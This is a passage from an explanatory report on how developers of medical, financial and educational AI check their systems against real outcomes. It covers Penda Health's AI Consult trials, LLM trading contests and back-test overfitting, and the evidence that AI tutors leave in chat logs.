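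Field visits can reveal a slow internet connection on the first morning, but they are expensive for the number of clinics they cover. HIT Consultant reports that Google's model had supported more than 600,000 screenings by the time the company was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand, and researchers can watch only a tiny fraction of those. The researchers also heard about patients largely through nurses, who may not know what happened after a patient left. Observers see private consultations too, so patients have to consent, and those who refuse go unobserved.

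### AI Consult and the clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' work. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

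When a clinician finishes filling in an important field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads the record so far. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark if it has advice the clinician may open, and a red mark for a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran but its results were hidden. The study covered 106 clinicians and almost 40,000 visits.

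Penda's staff spent the first month watching clinicians at every clinic. They found that the advice was arriving too late. The delay had not appeared in testing because far fewer people had been using the system at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had left for the pharmacy. At first, clinicians who could see the red warnings left about as many unresolved as those who could not. After the repairs and some coaching, the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

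To measure the effect on care, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives results from March onwards. The first two columns are approximate figures calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
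|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The doctors often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they did not know which group each record came from, random disagreement would not by itself favour AI Consult.

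The larger difficulty is that the raters judged written notes, which fail the recording test for independence described earlier because the tool also changes what clinicians write. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Suppose two clinicians both ask about allergies, but only the one with AI Consult gets a reminder to record the answer. A rater would find an error only in the other clinician's note, although both patients received the same care.

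Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the doctors' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. The researchers suggest that the difference may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. The clinicians had been revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria before a second language model graded them.

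### What patients said on the telephone

Penda already phoned patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they felt better, so the researchers could use answers that the tool had not recorded. Among patients who replied, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost the same share of each group had gone to another pharmacy or clinic.

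Only about 39% of patients answered the calls. If those who did not answer fared a third of a percentage point worse with AI Consult than without it, the half-point advantage would disappear. The study was also too small to detect that advantage reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, Penda would have needed about 24,000 answered calls in each group, more than three times as many as it had.

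Patients who do answer may also approve of bad care. When the doctors judged that a clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% when all the medicine was appropriate. Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one. A developer who counted visits elsewhere as failures would then reward unnecessary prescriptions.

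The calls added little to the burden of research because Penda made them anyway. Penda's general consent form covered the calls and the use of records without names for research. Patients had agreed to it at 78% of eligible visits. An ethics committee required no separate consent, so some patients may not have known that researchers were studying an AI tool used in their care.

### A trial in which fewer errors did not mean fewer failures

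*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that made far more effort to reach patients. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

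Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and called again daily if nobody answered. They lost touch with only about 1% of patients. Pairs of Kenyan family doctors, also unaware of the groups, then decided which of the reported problems were treatment failures. These included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

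Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 90 patients with the tool and 585 without it, while another had 329 with it and 24 without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

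The notes improved again, with expert reviewers more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. This would not necessarily have helped patients within two weeks, for several reasons.

Most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better, even after a mistake. In the earlier study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. AI Consult prevented treatment errors in about seven of every 100 visits. If an error adds five percentage points to a patient's chance of still feeling ill after a week, AI Consult would lower the share of patients who still feel ill by only 0.36 points.

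Warnings also have to change what clinicians do. Reviewers in the trial judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. There is little reason to expect a different result for a patient who leaves with the same medicine, even if the tool improves the written plan.

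Some benefits would appear only after the calls had ended. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart murmur in an infant. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Without the tool, Njeri says, "That child would have just gone home." If the parents of such a child noticed nothing in the next two weeks, a 14-day trial like this one would probably record no treatment failure. One clinician's story can't show how often that happens.

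The trial was also designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 13% reduction, the same as AI Consult's reduction in treatment errors, would require about 67,000 patients in each group under the same assumptions about clustering and statistical power. Agweyu and colleagues cite a similar estimate, of more than 100,000 patients in all, for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death, and they decided against extending the trial. The result therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

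Trials are slow, too. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled, and by then GPT-4o was an old model. The model cost an average of four cents per patient to run, almost certainly less than the two telephone calls. The trial excluded people who needed emergency treatment, could not give consent, or could not or would not take follow-up calls, so it provides little evidence about some of the patients whom a mistake could harm most. Participants gave written consent after hearing that an AI tool would assist clinicians.

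### Following patients through their records

Developers can sometimes learn what happened to patients without calling them. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes how Google ran a breast-screening model at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. Staff replaced patients' identities with codes before sending mammograms to the company's cloud system. The researchers tracked how often the model would have called women back and adjusted its cut-off to suit local conditions.

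In *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, researchers checked three months later which patients had cancer. The model had detected more of the cancers than the first human reader, with no statistically significant difference in specificity. This follow-up doesn't depend on anyone answering a phone, so it can include people who are too busy or ill to talk. But three months is short for a screening test, since it can take a year or more to learn that a negative result was wrong.

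Records also leave out anxiety, travel and time off work. Many hospitals cannot do even this limited follow-up. In *AI Monitoring*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American organisation, warns that linking predictions to later deaths or readmissions takes considerable time, data integration and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff or money to do it comprehensively.

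### Feedback buttons and incident reports

AI Consult had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Clinicians rated 19,493 of its 155,450 responses, or 12.5%, and approved of 94.5% of those. Because they skipped the rest, their approval rate across all responses could have been anywhere from 12% to 99%. The ratings did reveal faults early. The disapproval rate was about 13% in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the model's instructions, and between 4% and 7% in later weeks.

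Patients never saw the tool, so they had no feedback button. They could reach Penda's incident-reporting system only through staff, often the customer service team. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, seven from the AI Consult group and five from the other group. That is very few for almost 40,000 visits, since doctors would have found a treatment error in about half of them.

The 12 reports still contained information that the ratings could not supply. In one, an infant died after a visit in the first month. AI Consult had recommended oxygen and a check of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not always appear on the clinician's screen then. In another, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. The silent model had raised several red alerts that nobody could see. Such cases make hold-out groups hard to defend. Penda's quality team reviewed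 all the reports and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

In *Safe AI-enabled digital health technologies need built-in open feedback*, Mathias, Vasey and colleagues (2025) argue that AI health products should be required to collect feedback transparently through their own interfaces. This would help most with products that patients use themselves, such as symptom checkers. A patient who notices that the advice contradicts a known allergy could report it at once, without looking up the manufacturer's address. Transparency would also let outsiders see whether a company had failed to act on a repeated complaint.

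Reports sent through a required button are not a representative sample of a product's errors, because people can report only the errors they notice, and a missed diagnosis often looks like good news. Suppose a product makes 1,000 harmful mistakes a year, users notice 200 of them, and one in ten of those users reports it, so the developer receives 20 reports. If the developer halves the number of mistakes but also makes the button more prominent, so that three in ten users report what they notice, the number of reports rises to 30. The count is therefore a poor measure of safety, though each report may still describe a real fault.

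Successful products can get more patient comments than staff can easily read. If patients comment on 1% of ten million uses a year, the company gets 100,000 comments. At three minutes each, reading them takes 5,000 hours a year, roughly three full-time jobs. A language model could summarise them instead, but this would have the same recording problem as the bank chatbot's complaint form. A person could at least read a random sample of the originals and every report of serious harm.

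Open feedback also raises a privacy problem, because a few sentences about a rare disease and a local hospital can identify the writer. A company could publish the number and type of complaints, along with its responses, and keep the original text private. Built-in feedback leaves some of the work of finding faults to people who are already ill, and those who are confused or dying are least able to do it. Only clinicians see a tool like AI Consult, so patients would need another way to report problems, such as a telephone number on the visit summary.

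### Patients as paid advisers

A patient adviser can object to a design before anyone builds it. In Thailand, for example, someone who had lost a day's wages to an unnecessary referral might have questioned the rule that sent every patient with a rejected photograph to another clinic.

In the editorial *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, Price and the patient expert Von Raesfeld (2026) argue that developers and hospitals still rarely invite patients into partnerships of this kind. They want patients to help set alert thresholds, test prototypes and evaluate how a tool fits into care, with full pay and real voting power. Their main example is an alert that arrives within minutes when the patient must wait weeks to see a doctor. A developer might count the early detection as a success even though it only gives the patient several weeks of worry.

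Their article is an argument and doesn't test whether advisers improve products. Advisers could plausibly help with waiting, travel and confusing messages, which they know from experience, but they are less able to tell a developer how common a problem is. Five advisers who all dislike an alert might have unusual reasons, and people with the time and confidence to join a committee may have little in common with patients who miss appointments. Paying advisers makes it easier for poorer patients to take part, but a company that chooses and pays its own advisers may prefer those who agree with it.

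Advisers also take on a burden, since they may have to discuss their illness repeatedly with strangers, and a company can present their presence as approval even if it ignores their advice. The vote that Price and Von Raesfeld propose would make it harder for a company to claim that approval, particularly if it also had to record what the advisers opposed.

### Who should watch devices after they go on sale

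In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and received more than 100. MedTech Dive reports that device makers mostly opposed new requirements for all products. AdvaMed, a trade group, wrote that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking designs and monitoring products after sale, and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. It wanted the amount of monitoring to depend on risk.

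The Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further and suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. But a locked model can fail when its surroundings change, for example when a hospital adopts a new treatment or a nurse takes photographs in a dark room. AdvaMed's objection is more reasonable, since a tool that measures bones doesn't need the same follow-up as one that warns of sepsis. Still, published evidence of how patients fared with devices already on sale is hard to find, which suggests that existing rules are not enough.

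Hospitals supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that some hospitals, especially small rural ones, lack the staff and money for it. It also asked the FDA to concentrate on devices that diagnose or treat disease rather than on administrative tools or decision support for clinicians. AI Consult is decision support, and Kenya's device regulator decided that the tool was outside its scope. Tools of this kind could therefore reach many patients without anyone being required to monitor the tools.

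Patients asked for measures closer to their own experience. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, an American patients' group, listed extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress as harms that the usual reports rarely include. Von Raesfeld belongs to the same small group, and its presence in both debates may be a sign that few organised patients take part in them.

A request for comments is not binding, so manufacturers' duties stay the same unless the FDA adds requirements. Any new requirement would have to account for the fact that the manufacturer can change the model, but the hospital has the patients' telephone numbers and their permission to call. Giving those numbers to every manufacturer would seriously reduce patients' privacy. It would be more sensible for hospitals to ask the questions, and for manufacturers to pay for the calls and receive the answers without names.

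## How developers of financial AI test against markets and customers

Developers of trading models can check predictions directly against the prices that exchanges publish all day. They usually begin with a back-test, which runs the model on past prices and adds up what its trades would have earned.

A back-test on past prices is quick and cheap, but its orders never reach a market. A developer has to trade to find out whether anyone will accept an order, what the trade will cost, how far a large order will move the price and how rivals will respond.

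### One trade, from back-test to live order

Suppose a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after its shares close at $50.00. The shares open the next morning at $51.00 and close at $51.20. A model that processes headlines generates an instruction to buy 2,000 shares and sell them at the end of that day.

| Test | Buys at | Sells at | Fees per share | Profit on 2,000 shares |
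|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test that matches news to prices by date | $50.00 | $51.20 | – | $2,400 |
| Back-test that uses the time of publication | $51.00 | $51.20 | – | $400 |
| Paper trading | $51.03 | $51.20 | – | $340 |
| Live order for 100 shares | $51.05 | $51.18 | $0.02 | $220, scaled up from $11 |
| Live order for 2,000 shares | $51.10 | $51.13 | $0.02 | $20 |

A back-test that matches headlines to prices by date can buy at a price that was no longer available when the news came out. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of this mistake with a simple rule that buys a share after good headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait for the next opening price.

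Paper trading means placing simulated orders at live prices. In the example, the price rises three cents while the model works out its answer, a delay that a back-test can easily leave out. But simulated orders are still filled as if somebody would take the other side of the trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of mostly simulated accounts in which every paper order filled at the market price, with no slippage (the gap between the price a trader expects and the price it gets). The simulation also closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

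Trading methods sometimes do better in paper trading than in back-tests. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compares the two for 14 methods over the same period, from June to September 2026. Ten methods did better in paper trading, and for one method the two returns differed by 26 percentage points. A developer therefore can't correct a back-test by applying a standard discount.

A developer who trades 100 shares live buys at the seller's price, sells at the buyer's price and pays fees. The developer also learns whether the exchange accepts the order. The order is too small to show how a full-sized one would move the price. In the simulated market of *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026), a $100,000 account moved prices by well under 0.01%. Delay mattered much more. Under harsher assumptions, mainly about delay, the share of orders filled fell from around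 80% to between 37% and 54%.

If an order to buy 2,000 shares uses up the cheapest offers, the rest is filled at higher prices, so the order costs more than 20 times as much as one for 100 shares. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) models a price that moves quickly at the start of a large order, then more slowly, and partly returns afterwards. A developer can measure this by increasing the size of live orders in steps, though each step puts more money at risk.

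### How much performance falls after launch

Investors often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of cash, divided by how much the return varies. Investment banks use back-tests to sell ready-made strategies. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared the back-tests of 215 such strategies with their live results and found a median fall in the Sharpe ratio of 73%. With that fall, a ratio of 1.0 in the back-test becomes 0.27 in live use.

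Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in the back-test, and 65 had a negative ratio. The ratios of the most complex strategies fell by 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. This suggests overfitting, in which a developer tries so many rules that one of them fits past data by chance.

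Chance alone can produce an impressive back-test. The estimated yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of years of data. If a developer tries 1,000 unrelated and worthless strategies on five years of prices, the best of them will have a ratio of about 3.2/√5, or 1.4, even though its expected ratio on new data is zero.

The 73% may also understate the problem, because banks withdraw strategies that disappoint. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that the Sharpe ratios of withdrawn strategies fell by 90% after launch.

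*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) examined 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. After adjustment for volatility, annual returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points when the strategies went live. Most of what the back-tests predicted came from good conditions for that type of strategy, and returns fell most for strategies launched after an unusually good run. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, but the result does little to promote the firm. It implies that developers should compare a new strategy with similar ones over the same period, since a rising market can improve the returns of all of them.

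Rivals' responses are harder to test for. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 patterns that academics had found in share returns. The returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower after the period the academics had studied, and 58% lower after publication. Chance findings can explain at most the 26%, so investors who read the research and traded on it probably caused much of the further fall. McLean and Pontiff calculated the returns from recorded prices, without trading costs, so a real account would have earned less. A small live trade would not have revealed the later fall, because rivals can respond only once they have noticed the pattern.

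### Language models trading real money

Back-tests are even less reliable for large language models, because their training data may include text about the period being tested. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses were much worse for dates after its training data ended.

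Several groups have therefore let models trade live. Nof1, an American start-up, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows one trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 19 October 2025, with bitcoin at $107,982.50, the model ordered 0.62 bitcoin. The order filled at $108,026, so slippage cost about $27. The position was worth $67,000, more than six times the account, because the contest allowed borrowing. The model reviewed the position 443 times over almost 16 hours and held it until the price reached a preset target. The trade made about $1,800 before fees, but Claude lost $3,081 over the whole contest, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

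In Nof1's second round, models traded US technology stocks in four contests, each with different instructions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports the results. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models bet on events such as elections and the weather through Kalshi, a regulated exchange. Barton and colleagues ran the largest test, DX Terminal Pro, in which members of the public funded the accounts and one Qwen model traded in all of them.

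| Live test | Length | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | Just over two weeks | $10,000 for each of six models | Two gained 5% and 22%; four lost 31% to 63% |
| Alpha Arena, second round | Two weeks | $10,000 for each of eight models in each of four contests | 6 of 32 results were profitable; about a third of the money was gone at the end |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi | 57 days | $10,000 for each of six models | All six lost 16% to 31% |
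| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | 3,505 accounts funded by users | 16% of accounts made a profit; the median account lost about half |

Users of DX Terminal Pro withdrew 92% of all the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so as a group they lost a far smaller share of their money than the median user did. Some users may have taken their money out early, or a few large accounts may have done well. The six models in Prediction Arena lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, another betting exchange, where they traded for about half as long and could choose from many more bets.

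*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents can trade profitably in real time, and that its most consistent agent gained 8.6% on Tesla shares. But when several models compete, at least one will usually make money. ThinkAdvisor cites a blogger's survey of 11 AI trading contests, all of which had at least one profitable model, though the median model made money in only two.

### How much is luck

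The standard error of 1/√*T* also applies to live trading. Over two weeks it is about 5, so a trader with no skill could easily have an annualised Sharpe ratio anywhere between −10 and 10. Most investors would be glad to have a true ratio of 1, but it takes about four years to distinguish that from zero, and about 15 years for a ratio of 0.5.

Returns can also change with the random seed or the timing of trades. When Wang ran the same model twice on the same past period and changed only the random seed, the returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. By comparison, the best and worst of the six models were 8.7 points apart in 2026. Barton and colleagues moved one trading schedule by 15 minutes and turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

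Testing with more accounts adds little evidence if the accounts all make the same trades. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Barton and colleagues found in their later fleet that treating each position as a separate test made margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, as though they had six times as much data. They now count each day of trading as one observation.

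The losses are less likely to be pure luck than the gains, because every trade incurs a fee. In Alpha Arena's first round, Google's Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, almost a quarter of what it lost. Researchers have not found much skill behind the gains. Wang separated each return into the part that came from holding the market and common types of share, and the remainder, called alpha. None of the 91 back-test runs had a statistically significant alpha.

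Most of these tests used models from 2025 and early 2026, so stronger models might do better. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models and could not measure any difference in the quality of their decisions, although Fable cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper Qwen model. A replay can't show what any of them would have earned. Public results may also leave out successes. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, a finance newsletter, magis describes the results so far as "indistinguishable from random" and expects anyone with a working method to keep it secret.

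### Checking a bank's valuations

Trading profits are easy to calculate when an exchange publishes a price for everything in the account. But banks also hold contracts that rarely trade, and they value these with models. Traders may have a reason to prefer high valuations because their bonuses can depend on them. Banks therefore use independent price verification, in which staff outside the trading desk compare its valuations with recent trades, dealers' quotes or the average of valuations that other banks submit to a pricing service.

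Suppose a bank holds 1,000 identical contracts and its model values each at $104. If another such contract sold yesterday for $101, the staff who check the bank's valuations can cut the total by $3,000. If nobody has traded one for seven months, they may have only five dealers' quotes, from $98 to $105. That range includes the model's figure, but also one $6 lower. If the dealers all use similar models, their quotes may agree closely even though none of them knows what a buyer would pay. The staff then have no independent contact with the market, even if they are independent of the bank's traders.

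An internal price check can also fail when outside evidence exists. In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London began to value large credit positions near the favourable end of dealers' quotes instead of at the midpoint. A US Senate investigation found that the office's price-checking staff had allowed this. The bank's trading partners disputed the valuations and up to $690 million of collateral, the security that each side posts against losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, and the positions eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The disputes were better evidence than the internal check because the trading partners had their own money at stake.

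### What Zillow learned from buying houses

Houses are hard to value because each one is different and may not sell for years. Zillow, an American property website, published automated estimates of house prices. In 2018 it also began to buy homes from their owners, repair them and resell them. Each resale gave it a price that a buyer had paid, which is much better evidence of a home's value than another estimate.

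Zillow got that evidence late. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. The homes it sold were mostly ones it had bought months earlier, when prices were rising fast, so it could learn little from their profits about the offers it was making that summer. In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut the value of its unsold homes by $304 million. It told shareholders that it had made a return of almost 6% per home in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth.

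Outsiders could see part of the problem from public listings. Around the time of the closure, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, looked at 650 of Zillow's homes and found that the company had listed about two-thirds of them for less than it had paid.

Zillow attributed its losses to home prices being much less predictable than it had expected. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised the model's offers in order to buy more homes, which would make the losses partly the result of a human decision. Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad stayed in business, so market conditions alone may not explain the losses. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion the following year, which supports Zillow's view that the business was very risky.

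Zillow may also have overpaid because of which owners accepted its offers. This can happen even when a model's errors average zero. Suppose 200 homes are each worth $300,000 to Zillow, and it offers $310,000 for half of them and $290,000 for the rest. If 60 owners accept the high offer and 20 accept the low one, Zillow overpays by $5,000 per home on average. Owners who know of a problem the model missed, such as a damp cellar, are especially likely to accept. A back-test on all past house sales would miss this effect, because it would include homes whose owners would have refused Zillow's offer.

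These explanations could all be true, and the public figures can't show how much each contributed. Zillow could have had an earlier warning from the share of owners who accepted its offers, which it knew within days. A sudden rise in that share can mean that offers are too high, but also that owners are in a hurry to move. Zillow could also have had independent appraisers value a random sample of the homes it was about to buy, or limited its purchases until it had resold more of the homes it already owned.

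### What US regulators expect of banks

Zillow was not a bank, so bank supervisors did not review its models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance for banks, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes several practices relevant to independent contact with markets.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If the differences are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance counts back-testing as one form of this analysis, so a bank could follow it without running a live trial. For a credit score, outcomes analysis also leaves out applicants the bank would normally reject, unless it has approved some of them at random.

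Effective challenge is critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It would have helped at JPMorgan, where the price checkers evidently lacked that influence. But these reviewers, like outside auditors, may have no independent contact with customers or markets.

The guidance also recommends input from a model's users, meaning people such as business managers, who may notice when a result makes no sense. It does not mention seeking input from borrowers, who are affected by the decision. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a loan that a customer repays by skipping meals might not count as a problem.

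SR 26-2 is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. Banks must therefore decide for themselves which controls to use for a language model that trades or answers customers.

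The same announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rescinded older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. Like the FDA's request for comments on medical devices, this request would not bind anyone.

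### What customers can add

Repayment records show that a borrower paid late, but not why. If an interviewer learns that the payment falls due on the first of the month and the borrower's wages arrive on the fifth, the lender can move the date. A model trained on the records alone might classify the borrower as a bad risk.

Complaints can reveal a problem that a lender was not looking for, though the customer's explanation may be wrong. In November 2019, several couples complained that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, had given the husband a far higher limit than the wife. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, but it did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Many people had assumed that couples who share their money also share a credit record. The complaints were a poor guide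 to bias in the model, but they did show that customers could not understand its decisions.

Disputes are narrower and easier to check because the customer points to a particular record, but they miss people who have never looked at their records. For a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people review their credit reports. About 26% found an error that might matter, and 21% disputed an error and got at least one report changed. A bureau that counted only the disputes it normally received could not have estimated these rates. Each such error is also a faulty input to a lender's credit score, and the score will look normal on a dashboard.

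Complaints also miss people who don't know that a model made the decision, who can't write confidently in the lender's language, or who fear that complaining will affect their next loan. Rejected applicants have little reason to stay in touch. A lender can reach more of these people by interviewing a random sample of all applicants, including rejected ones. Borrowers may hide money troubles from a company that could raise their interest rate, so an interviewer from outside the company helps, as in the South African loan experiment. Interviewing costs more than collecting complaints, and still misses people who have moved or changed their number.

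### Is profit enough?

Some traders would consider all this unnecessary, because profit already shows whether a model works. This is close to right for a firm that trades small amounts of its own money in a busy market. The firm wants profit, the exchange sets the prices, and the firm's orders are too small to affect them much.

Even then, the firm needs years of results to rule out luck, and some risks may not appear in that time. Suppose a strategy earns $1,000 in 99 months out of 100 and loses $150,000 in the other. It loses $510 a month on average, but it has a 70% chance of going three years without a losing month. The developer would learn more by asking what could cause the large loss than by waiting another year.

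Profit is even weaker evidence when the firm calculates it from its own valuations, as JPMorgan did, or when the result arrives after the firm has committed much more money, as at Zillow. Profit also doesn't show why a system made money. When Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions to hold more cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. In a falling market, that shift would have limited its losses and looked like skill at choosing shares.

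The claim fails most clearly when the profit comes from customers. The South African lender's profits, for example, did not show how its loans had affected borrowers. DX Terminal Pro charged 2.3% on each trade, which comes to about $460,000 on the roughly $20 million its users' accounts traded. A company that keeps such fees can profit even if most of its customers lose money.

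## How developers of educational AI learn from students and teachers

An AI tutor can also earn money without helping the people who use it. Schools pay about $15 a year for each pupil who uses the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, and the price is the same if the pupil never asks the tutor a question. Developers can count every message, but they need evidence from outside the chat to find out whether pupils learn anything.

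### What chat logs leave out

Chat logs contain nothing from pupils who never open the tool. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use educational software as directed. Suppose 1,000 pupils have an AI tutor, and the 50 who use it properly gain ten points on a test while the rest gain nothing. The average gain is half a point, but most of the logs come from the 50 who gained ten.

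Those 50 may also have done well without the tutor. Barshay reports on Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may already have been keener on maths.

In two trials of an AI reading platform, *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found that nearly half of the children who worked without a human helper never used the platform, even though lesson time was set aside for it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a helper raised weekly use by one to four minutes but did not raise achievement.

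Logs also record a copied answer as correct, and they stop when the pupil logs off, so they can't show what the pupil has forgotten by the following week. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, an exam taken without the chatbot revealed a learning loss that hadn't appeared in the practice scores.

If only teachers use an educational AI tool, its logs may contain no data about pupils. FutureEd describes a randomised trial in which pupils felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant, and pupils of weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. Counting the lesson plans produced would have made the assistant look useful despite these effects.

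### Watching lessons and listening to pupils

An observer in the classroom can see why a log is empty. The tablet may have lost its connection, or the pupil may be unable to read the reply. Observers can make their visits comparable by agreeing in advance what to record, such as what each pupil is doing every five minutes. Two observers can also watch some of the same lessons to check that their records agree.

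Observers can change the lessons they watch. For the trial reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's partners stationed a monitor at each of 12 schools in Sierra Leone but told the monitors to stay outside the classrooms unless a device failed. This kept the lessons more natural, but the researchers had to rely on teachers to report much of what happened inside.

Pupils can explain their reasoning by thinking aloud as they work. Suppose a tutor asks which is larger, 2/3 or 1/4, and a pupil picks 2/3. The log shows a correct answer. If she says she chose it because 2 is larger than 1, the developer learns that she will probably also make the mistake of picking 2/5 over 1/2.

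A few sessions in which pupils talk while they work can reveal common problems. With five randomly chosen pupils, a developer has an 83% chance of seeing a misunderstanding that affects 30% of pupils, but only a 23% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. Talking can also slow pupils down or help them notice their own mistakes, so their scores in these sessions are a poor guide to how they would do in ordinary use.

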